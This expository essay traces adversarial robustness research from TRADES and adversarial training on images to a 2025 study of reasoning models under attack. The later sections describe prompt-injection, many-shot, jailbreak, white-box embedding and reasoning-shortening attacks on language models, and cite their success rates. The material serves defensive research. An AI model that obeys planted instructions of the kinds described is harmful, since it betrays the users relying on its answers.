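# Yaodong Yu's inference-time robustness result and the earlier research on adversarial robustness

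## Adversarial examples and the record of defences against them

Yaodong Yu is a computer scientist who works on adversarial robustness, a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. He has co-written two papers on the subject that take very different approaches. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, a method of training image classifiers on attacked images. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's reasoning models (language models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer) think for longer, and found that many attacks then succeeded less often. They did not train the models against the attacks they tested.

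Yu is the second of six authors on TRADES, which he worked on as a student at the University of Virginia and as an intern at Petuum. He is the sixth of eleven authors on the 2025 paper. Its first three authors, Wojciech Zaremba, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and Boaz Barak, share equal credit. Between the two papers, Yu did his doctoral work at Berkeley, where his student homepage lists Michael I. Jordan, a co-author of TRADES, as one of his two advisers. In a Future of Life Institute profile from those years, he said he was interested in the theoretical foundations of "fragile" machine learning systems. The University of Maryland now lists him as an assistant professor of computer science.

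### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, whose second author is the first author of the 2025 paper. They took an image x that a classifier f got right, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

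minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. They could not solve the problem exactly for a neural network, so they used an approximate solution, which worked on every network and image they tried. The well-known classifier AlexNet labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich", though a person could hardly see the alterations. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits barely legible reduced accuracy to about 50%, while optimised changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

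Some of these images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different data, at rates from 2% to 87% in the digit experiments. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets many tiny changes to an input add up when they all push the output in the same direction. They used this idea to generate adversarial examples quickly and included them in training. This was an early form of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked inputs generated during training.

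A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, the stated limits on what an attacker knows and may change. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) showed a photograph that a classifier recognises as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a nearly invisible change, the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence. A perturbation budget, ε, usually limits how much each pixel value may change. With ε = 8/255, a value of 100 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale may range from 92 to 108.

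In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the classifier's internals and compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the classifier's error. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps of this kind and brings the image back within the allowed perturbation after each one. A black-box attacker can only query the classifier or work on a substitute. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial image on a substitute and then sends it to the real target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about a defence, such as a noise filter in front of the classifier, and designs around it.

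Researchers evaluate a classifier by its natural accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs it gets right, and its robust accuracy, the share it still gets right when each input is attacked within the budget. For language models, they more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the desired output. Testers can only measure robust accuracy against a particular attack, and a weak attack makes any model look robust, so every published figure for robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

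### Gradient masking and the re-tests

Most of the early defences failed against new attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading conference. Seven of them appeared strong because of gradient masking, which hides the gradients attackers use to find adversarial examples but doesn't remove the model's weakness. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on attackers that each defence was designed for.

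The masking took several forms. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, a step function with no useful slope for PGD to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier normally but substituted a smooth function when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0%. Stochastic activation pruning switches neurons off at random. Its inventors had attacked it with one gradient step based on one random draw; averaging the gradient over ten draws at every step reduced its accuracy to 0% as well. PixelDefend first cleans the image with a generative model, a computation so long that the gradient shrinks towards zero during backpropagation. Replacing that stage with a simple approximation when computing the gradient reduced accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

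When Zhang, Yu and colleagues presented TRADES, they reprinted five of the re-test results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The defences kept 0%, 5%, 0%, 9% and 15% robust accuracy. The list makes the defences look slightly worse than they were. The 15% is for a method that Athalye and colleagues had found free of masking, and whose inventors had claimed only 16%, at about half the usual budget. The 5% is for a detector that its inventors had not proposed as a defence. The figures for thermometer encoding and PixelDefend leave out the adversarial training that their inventors had proposed to combine with them. With adversarial training, thermometer encoding kept 30%, still less than the 47% that adversarial training kept by itself.

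Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of gradient masking, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, or an attack with an unlimited budget that fails. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs miss some cases. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, had already described a second round of re-tests, in which he and three colleagues broke thirteen more defences. Ten of the papers had at least tried an adaptive attack, which he counted as progress. But the defences failed in the same way as those of 2018, and some of the papers included long arguments that their defences did not mask gradients.

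Yu has encountered this failure in his own work. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied neural ODEs, networks in which a numerical solver computes a layer by following a differential equation from input to output. They designed a version that is provably stable, meaning that a small enough change to the input can cause only a small change to the output. A network with this block as its first layer and no adversarial training reached 91.57% natural accuracy and 62.35% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. A comparable network trained with TRADES reached 76.29% and 45.24%. By these numbers, the new design seemed to avoid the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy that TRADES is named after.

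The authors then tried two other attacks. One that optimises a different error measure reduced the new network's robust accuracy to 0%, and one that uses no gradients reduced it to 11.68%, while the TRADES network kept 39.77% and 65.97% respectively. They traced the new network's apparent robustness to its solver, which disturbs the gradients by adjusting its step size to each input. With a fixed step size, robust accuracy was 0% even against ordinary PGD. The stability proof was correct but didn't protect the network, because it establishes that some safe radius exists without showing how large it is.

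### Spending computation at test time

Before the 2025 paper, researchers had already tried to improve robustness with inference-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a query. Zaremba and colleagues point to earlier work on images, especially randomized smoothing, which, unlike nearly all the defences above, comes with a guarantee.

In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the classifier picks most often. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Then no change shorter than

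R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 99% to 1%, R comes to about 0.58. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Its one soft spot is that p_A and p_B are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies, often 100,000, so each certificate carries a small, known chance of error.

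On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, however, Cohen and colleagues could certify only 49% of images at radius 0.5, and natural accuracy fell to 67%. At radius 3 they could certify only 12%. These radii are also small compared with the pixel budget, because changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 makes a change of length 12.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57% to 71%. They put a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier, without retraining either. Each certificate required 10,000 noisy copies of the input. At radius 3 they reached 13%, which was lower than earlier methods had achieved.

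DiffPure, a related defence without the vote or the proof, adds noise to drown out the attacker's change and then uses a diffusion model to restore a clean picture. Its inventors reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, developed a better way to test such defences, which lowered the figure to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) re-tested DiffPure using full gradients through the restoration process and averaging over many noise draws, and reported 45.83%.

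DiffPure was no exception. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an extra optimisation on each input, either to clean the image or to adjust the model. Here are six of them, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| What the defence computes for each image | Cost of an answer | Robust accuracy reported | After re-test | Same model without it |
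|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE layer on top of a TRADES model | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Changes that raise confidence in the model's first guess | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Changes that make a detector of attacks less suspicious | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Repeated denoising with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Changes that restore the statistical structure of natural images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
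| Changes that make predictions agree across altered copies | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defences made a robust model slightly worse. The neural ODE defence combines the two strands of Yu's early work. Its apparent gain arose because the standard attack package returned the original photograph whenever an attack on the TRADES model failed, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. The second defence could not have worked, because raising a model's confidence in its prediction does not change the prediction. Repeated denoising did help, raising accuracy under attack from zero to 34%, but it took 176 times as much computation and still fell well short of a plain TRADES model.

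Croce and colleagues still thought the approach promising, but in their evidence the only reliable effect of the extra computation was to make the defences harder to test. This matters for reasoning models, which feed each piece of output back in as input for the next. Athalye and colleagues had identified this kind of repeated evaluation as a common cause of vanishing gradients, so a gradient attack may fail against a long chain of reasoning because the gradients vanish rather than because the model is robust.

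### From images to language models

Zaremba and colleagues open their paper with a 2024 remark by Carlini that his field wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere". In the transcript of his talk, Carlini says more mildly that researchers "have made very limited progress on this one small problem", which is classifying images correctly when an attacker with full access to the model may alter any pixel. He allowed that this may have been too hard a target. His main evidence was that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 climbed until about 2020 and then levelled off, and that the accuracy of a defence from a top security conference that year fell from 92% to 5% after he changed one character in the attack code. "Nowhere" does seem too strong, since adversarial training held up when re-tested and certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 71% in about three years.

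Carlini told this story to alignment researchers as a warning. He granted that text might be easier to defend than images, because it gives an attacker far fewer dimensions to work in. But he said he could find out in two days whether a new image defence worked, and he knew of nobody who could do that for a language model.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, February 2025) expanded the warning into a full argument. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, whereas an attack on a chatbot succeeds if the answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition. The chatbot's attacker may also write anything, so there is no set limit on inputs under which to compare defences. Text comes in discrete units, which makes gradient methods less effective, and people still found more damaging inputs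 than automated searches did. The results are hard to score too. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but an attack can fool the judge along with its target, and a defence that uses the same judge as a filter will get a perfect score by construction. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers cannot repeat earlier tests.

Zaremba and colleagues had avoided part of this problem a month earlier by working mainly with tasks with one checkable answer, such as arithmetic. A checkable answer settles whether an attack succeeded, but researchers can still disagree about whether a stronger attack exists.

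## How adversarial training and TRADES work, and what they cost

Of the defences that researchers re-tested in 2018, adversarial training held up best. Its standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training searches for network weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how far the network's output is from the right label. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter every image first, and minimised the loss that resulted:

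minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the attacker's change, ‖δ‖∞ the largest change to any single pixel value, and E the average over images. A network with almost no loss on this objective would resist every attack within the budget, including unknown ones. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a neural network, so training approximates it with a particular attack, and the result depends on how good that attack is.

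### The attack inside the training loop

For each batch of images, the algorithm first attacks the network as it currently stands. It starts from a random point x′ within the budget around each image and repeats the PGD step

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, the same for every pixel value, and Π brings the image back within the budget. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.

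The algorithm then trains the network on the attacked images, with their original labels, by adjusting the weights slightly to lower the loss. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

The update does not account for how the worst attack changes when the weights change. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks meet neither condition, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. A more serious worry was that PGD might get stuck and miss much more damaging changes to the image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

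A network trained against a weaker attack, a single large gradient step per image, learned to recognise those particular alterations and had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image. A much wider network trained the same way reached 87.3% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 PGD steps. With ordinary training, it reached 95.2% natural accuracy.

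### From the error decomposition to the TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues wanted to control that loss of natural accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and the classifier answers with the sign of a score f(x). Its robust error is the probability that some change within the budget produces a wrong answer. If the classifier already gets the unaltered image wrong, the attacker has nothing to do, and the image counts towards the natural error. If the classifier gets the unaltered image right, the attacker can only succeed when the decision boundary, where the answer flips, lies within ε of the image. Call the probability of that the boundary error. No image belongs to both groups, so

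robust error = natural error + boundary error.

This holds for any classifier on any data, but it does not show that reducing one kind of error increases the other. Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy example to show that. Take ε = 0.1 and let x be a random number between 0 and 1. The true label is negative from 0 to 0.1, positive from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on through ten alternating intervals. The best ordinary classifier labels every unaltered input correctly. But every point is within 0.1 of a boundary, so an attacker can always change the classifier's answer. For example, 0.23 is negative, but a shift of 0.08 takes it to 0.31, which the classifier labels positive. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

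| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Training can't minimise these errors directly, because an error count jumps between 0 and 1 and gives the gradient nothing to follow. Zhang and colleagues replaced both with smooth losses and proved that the result bounds the robust error from above. For networks with more than two classes, they minimise

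E[ L(f(X), Y) + max over X′ within ε of X of L(f(X), f(X′)) / λ ].

L(f(X), Y) is the ordinary training loss on the unaltered image X with label Y, and it keeps natural accuracy up. L(f(X), f(X′)) compares the network's outputs on the original and attacked images. It is small when the output hardly changes within the budget, even if the output is wrong, so minimising it pushes the decision boundary away from the images. λ balances the two terms. A large λ gives nearly ordinary training, and a small λ puts most of the weight on stability. In the toy example, the solution to the two-class version of the objective approaches the best ordinary classifier as λ goes to infinity, and "always positive" as λ goes to zero.

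The training loop resembles that of Mądry and colleagues, but the attacker ignores the label and tries to change the network's output as much as possible. The change in output and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the algorithm adds a little random noise before the first step.

The theory supports the method less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The bound is the tightest that holds for all possible data, but it may be looser for photographs. In a test on handwritten 1s and 3s, the bound was roughly twice the measured robust error, which was about 0.006. Zhang and colleagues took the difference of less than 0.007 as confirmation. They call the extension to more than two classes a heuristic.

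### What TRADES gained and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues tested TRADES on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255). With 1/λ = 1, the model reached 88.64% natural accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy. With 1/λ = 6, it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. Mądry and colleagues' model reached 87.30% and 47.04%, so TRADES with 1/λ = 1 beat it on both measures. The TRADES model with 1/λ = 6 misclassified about 15% of unaltered photographs, about three times as many as an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture, which had 95.29% natural accuracy.

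The tradeoff between robust and natural accuracy worsens as robustness increases. On a smaller network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered natural accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered natural accuracy by 5. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same range of settings lowered natural accuracy by a quarter of a point.

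TRADES was also the basis of the winning entry, out of about 2,000 submissions, in the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Attackers could see only each model's answers, and a model's score was the average size of the smallest change that fooled it. The winning entry scored 11.41% higher than the runner-up.

Adversarial training also requires more computation. Zhang and colleagues say it is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, as expected when each update follows ten attack steps. Some faster variants lose only a few points of robustness.

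### How TRADES fared in later tests

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, is now the usual test. It combines three gradient attacks with one that only queries the model, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, lists the 1/λ = 6 model at 53.08% robust accuracy, about three and a half points less than the original paper reported. The model of Mądry and colleagues fell three points to 44.04%. Both drops are small compared with those of the defenses that were broken in 2018.

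However, training with TRADES can go wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and varied only the random seed between runs. A normal run scored 24.4% against PGD and 20.3% against AutoAttack. An unstable run scored higher against PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% against AutoAttack. AutoAttack's query-only attack caused most of this drop, which is a sign of gradient masking. They attribute the problem to the network overfitting to TRADES's own attack, which compares two outputs without using the label. In some epochs, the network even classified attacked training images more accurately than unaltered ones.

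All of Li and colleagues' runs were unstable at 1/λ = 1. At 1/λ = 3, the share of unstable runs varied with batch size and learning rate, and at 1/λ = 6 it was at most one in ten. The well-known TRADES model used 1/λ = 6 and has passed AutoAttack. The 49.14% figure for 1/λ = 1 is less reliable, because RobustBench does not list that model and its batch size and learning rate were ones at which all of Li and colleagues' runs were unstable. However, Zhang and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, where such instability is less likely.

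### Whether the trade-off is inherent

In the toy example, the true label can change within the attacker's budget. When the attacker moves 0.23 to 0.31, the correct label becomes "positive", but a classifier that predicts "positive" is marked wrong. By this report's definition, 0.31 is not an adversarial example. The toy example proves that robustness and accuracy can conflict, but only for data in which an allowed change can move an input from one class to another.

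Photographs don't seem to be like that at the usual budgets. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, pointed out that people can hardly see the changes, so a person is an accurate and robust classifier. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly seven times the budget of 0.031. Hongyang Zhang, the first author of TRADES, is one of that paper's five authors.

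They used this separation to prove that a perfect classifier exists. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier chooses whichever class has the nearest member. If an attacker changes an image of a cat by less than r, the result is less than r from a cat image and more than r from every image of another class, so the answer stays "cat". But building this classifier would require every possible image of a cat, and the proof doesn't show how to learn it from 50,000 training images. The measured distances also cover only the images in the dataset.

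The difficulty seems to lie in learning. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a TRADES network withstood PGD on about 91% of the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on, but on only 49% of new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random neurons during training, raised the 49% to 52% without lowering natural accuracy.

Raghunathan and colleagues showed how a shortage of data can produce the trade-off even when a perfect classifier exists and every added example is labeled correctly. Suppose inputs have two features, x₁ and x₂, the true rule is y = x₁, and the training data so far don't determine the weight on either feature. A learner that prefers small weights sets both to zero, which is wrong for x₁ but happens to be right for x₂. If we add one correct example, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, y = 1, the smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. The weight on x₁ is now closer to correct,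 but the weight on x₂ is wrong, and total error rises if the variance of x₂ in the real data is more than three times that of x₁. Adversarial training adds many such examples near each image, and they can increase the network's error elsewhere in the same way.

If this is right, more data should help, and on CIFAR-10 the loss of natural accuracy from adversarial training did shrink as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images and a second network then trains adversarially on all the images. With 500,000 extra images, TRADES improved from 84.0% to 89.7% in natural accuracy and from 55.4% to 63.1% in robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method removes the trade-off entirely in a simple linear setting, but the trade-off remained on photographs, where an ordinary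 network trained with the same extra images had 96.4% natural accuracy.

So the trade-off seems to come from limited data and current training methods, at least when the attacker can make only small changes to the input. It may be unavoidable when larger changes are allowed. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof that, for simple models, the trade-off persists even with unlimited data if the attacker can change an input enough to change its true label.

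### Adversarial training at scale

The leaderboard bears this out, since natural and robust accuracy have risen together since 2019. These are RobustBench's AutoAttack scores for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| TRADES with robust self-training, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
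| Larger network, extra photographs, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry, in the last row, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), which used a larger network and six times as many synthetic images as the 2023 model to gain three points. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between 2017 and 2020 and by 8 in the next four years, so Carlini's remark that progress levelled off around 2020 only slightly overstates the slowdown. On CIFAR-100, the best model has only 42.66% robust accuracy, with 75.22% natural accuracy.

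Two entries from 2024 combine a robust network with a second network. They reach 68% and 70% robust accuracy, and both reach 95% natural accuracy, as high as the ordinary model in the table. The comparison is biased in their favor because the ordinary model is much smaller.

RobustBench accepts only defences that give the same output for the same input, have usable gradients and run no optimisation at test time. These rules exclude most defences that only make attacks harder to compute. They also exclude most of the test-time methods in the previous section, so we can't tell from the leaderboard whether computation at test time would add robustness.

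The largest experiment is on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about a billion parameters, five times the previous largest, on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To save computation, their method, AdvXL, does most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finishes with a short stage on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a smaller trial, shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters and lowered natural and robust accuracy by about two points each.

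The large network reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. The code page for *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* lists the network's natural accuracy as 83.9%. The budget is half that used for CIFAR-10, so the scores aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

AdvXL trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, but some of its robustness carried over to attacks limited in other ways. The network's accuracy was 70.4% when the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 2, and 46.7% when the sum of the absolute pixel changes was limited to 75.

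## What the 2025 experiments on reasoning models found

Zaremba and colleagues tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In the text experiments, they also did not prompt the models to reason about security. They only asked for more or less reasoning, using the same control that improves the models' answers to ordinary questions.

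In most experiments, the researchers also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attack text or the number of attempts. They sampled many answers at each combination of reasoning effort and attacker strength and recorded how often the attack succeeded. Varying the attacker's strength shows whether extra reasoning still helps against a stronger attacker.

The 2025 paper calls tasks with checkable answers unambiguous. These include arithmetic, answering questions from a web page, and an internal test of compliance with some clear-cut OpenAI rules. Requests for harmful information are ambiguous, because even human judges often disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules.

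### An arithmetic problem with an attacker's text in it

Each arithmetic prompt begins with an instruction to ignore everything between two markers. The attacker may write anything there except the closing marker. The real problem, for example 66 × 53, follows that marker. The numbers are two-digit in the paper's text and sample problems, but "four-digit" in some captions. Depending on the version, the attacker wants the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Zaremba and colleagues ran the same three versions on harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions.

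A many-shot attack fills the span with examples of the wrong behaviour, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input. The paper includes one model's reasoning after 22 examples that all gave 42 as the answer. The reasoning described the message and its pattern, and considered 42 as a possible answer. It then returned to the rule, placed the examples inside the ignored span and the last question outside it, and multiplied to get 3,498.

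One such transcript suggests why longer reasoning can help, though it doesn't prove how the defence works. The prompt contains the rule, but applying it takes several steps. A model that answers at once has to do them all while reading text that is mostly the attacker's examples, whereas one that reasons first can write down the rule and which text it covers, then use those notes to answer.

Zaremba and colleagues say that a model needs four things to respond safely under attack. There must be a specification (a rule for what to do, refuse or ignore), and the model must know it, apply it correctly to unfamiliar cases, and be able to tell instructions from data. They claim that reasoning helps only with applying the specification. The arithmetic prompts largely supply the rest, since they state the rule in full and mark the untrusted text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out on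 his weblog that telling instructions from data is the central difficulty of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. A language model receives both in a single stream of text.

### Results on tasks with clear rules

On the arithmetic tasks, longer many-shot attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed length their success rate approached zero as the model reasoned more. In some versions, the success rate rose first because the model needed some reasoning to do what the attacker wanted. For instance, to give seven times the correct answer, it had to solve the problem and then multiply.

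The many-shot attack is the same for every model, and many image defences that survived fixed attacks had later failed against adaptive ones. Zaremba and colleagues therefore also used an automated attacker, a smaller reasoning model that read about its failed attempts and tried again, up to 25 times. More reasoning by the target model also lowered the attacker's success on arithmetic and on the rule-following test.

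To test prompt injection, Zaremba and colleagues gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to reply with a particular word instead. More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. In a version with several pages, the rate approached zero once reasoning passed a certain amount, and planting 256 instructions instead of one made little difference. But the attacker only added requests for a keyword and left the rest of the page unchanged, and Zaremba and colleagues suggest testing stronger injections in future work.

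Tests with more persistent attackers have found much smaller benefits. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, working as agents with simulated tools, to break their rules. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning did almost nothing for o3-mini, and the organisers called the evidence inconclusive. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a language model trained to write injections succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra on 19.4% of single attempts at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that found all 13 models vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. That competition didn't test the effect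 of reasoning, because the organisers turned it off for most of the models.

Zaremba and colleagues' most powerful attack was white-box, meaning that the attacker had access to the model's internals. A language model converts each piece of text into an embedding vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. The attacker inserted vectors that need not correspond to any text and adjusted them by gradient descent until the model gave the wrong answer. Zaremba and colleagues then tested the vectors on new problems. Ordinary users can't attack a model this way, so the results are a rough upper limit on how well an attacker could do.

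A small number of unrestricted vectors brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. Some of these vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the normal length, so Zaremba and colleagues also tested vectors capped at normal length. More reasoning helped in nearly all tasks, but attacks with enough capped vectors still worked well at every effort level tested. The models did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

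In one successful attack, the model solved an algebra problem correctly, noted that it should ignore the marked span, and wrote that the answer was 259, but still gave the attacker's answer, 42, as its final answer. The attack had optimised the vectors to make the model's normal reasoning end in that answer.

The capped results may overstate robustness because the cap also makes good vectors harder to find, and Zaremba and colleagues say they are less confident that no stronger attack exists. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a later paper, says the benefit of extra reasoning fades when attackers can use gradients.

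### What human testers found

Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They tried to make it break OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, and expert judges decided whether they had succeeded. After collecting 20 successful prompts for each level, Zaremba and colleagues tried each prompt at the other four levels.

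| Effort level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of the 80 prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed an average of only about 23 attempts at the highest level, though this was about twice as many as at the lowest. Each level had only 20 successes, so the small differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 are probably due to chance. The fall in transferred attacks may be somewhat exaggerated, because each level was tested on a different set of prompts. The prompts that had succeeded at the highest level were all tested at the lowest level, but none were retested at the highest.

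### Why misuse requests were different

Zaremba and colleagues also tested the models on requests for harmful information, using a version of the StrongREJECT benchmark. They applied 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to 60 forbidden requests. For each request they averaged the scores of only the worst 10% of responses, as if the attacker roughly knew which jailbreaks would work best. The models' scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

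The researchers then gave the automated attacker the forbidden requests and let it write any prompt that might draw out relevant information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort, and the researchers found little evidence that more reasoning helped the model resist.

They attribute this to the test rather than the models. Many of the requests concern information that has both harmful and legitimate uses, and the attacker usually tried early on to remove any sign of bad intent. The model could then answer without breaking its policies, but the grader compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a success for the attacker. In an example from a related test, the model described in general terms how people had plagiarised academic work in the past. The grader marked this as help with wrongdoing, though Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing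 illegal in it.

The results from human testers give this explanation some support, since expert judges applied OpenAI's own policies in those tests and more reasoning did help. But Zaremba and colleagues don't report how many of the automated attacker's successes broke those policies. If few did, we can learn little about robustness from the experiment. If many did, reasoning failed against an adaptive attacker on the kind of task that matters most for safety.

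Reasoning also can't fix a rule that has a loophole. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the specification to the law. A judge with more time can apply a clear law more reliably, but someone else has to write the law. They deliberately concentrated on clear rules, but real attackers can look for unclear ones.

More reasoning does seem to help with harmful requests when the harm is hard to notice. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b on requests whose harmful purpose the model had to piece together from its input. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. In one set of these tests, the model's rate of failing to identify the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%.

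### Reasoning cut short or wasted

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less and made many-shot attacks on it more successful. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview, though they note that other prompts might do better. A monitor could catch such attacks by flagging unusually short reasoning. The researchers also checked whether their other attacks worked by shortening the models' reasoning, and found that most hardly changed its length.

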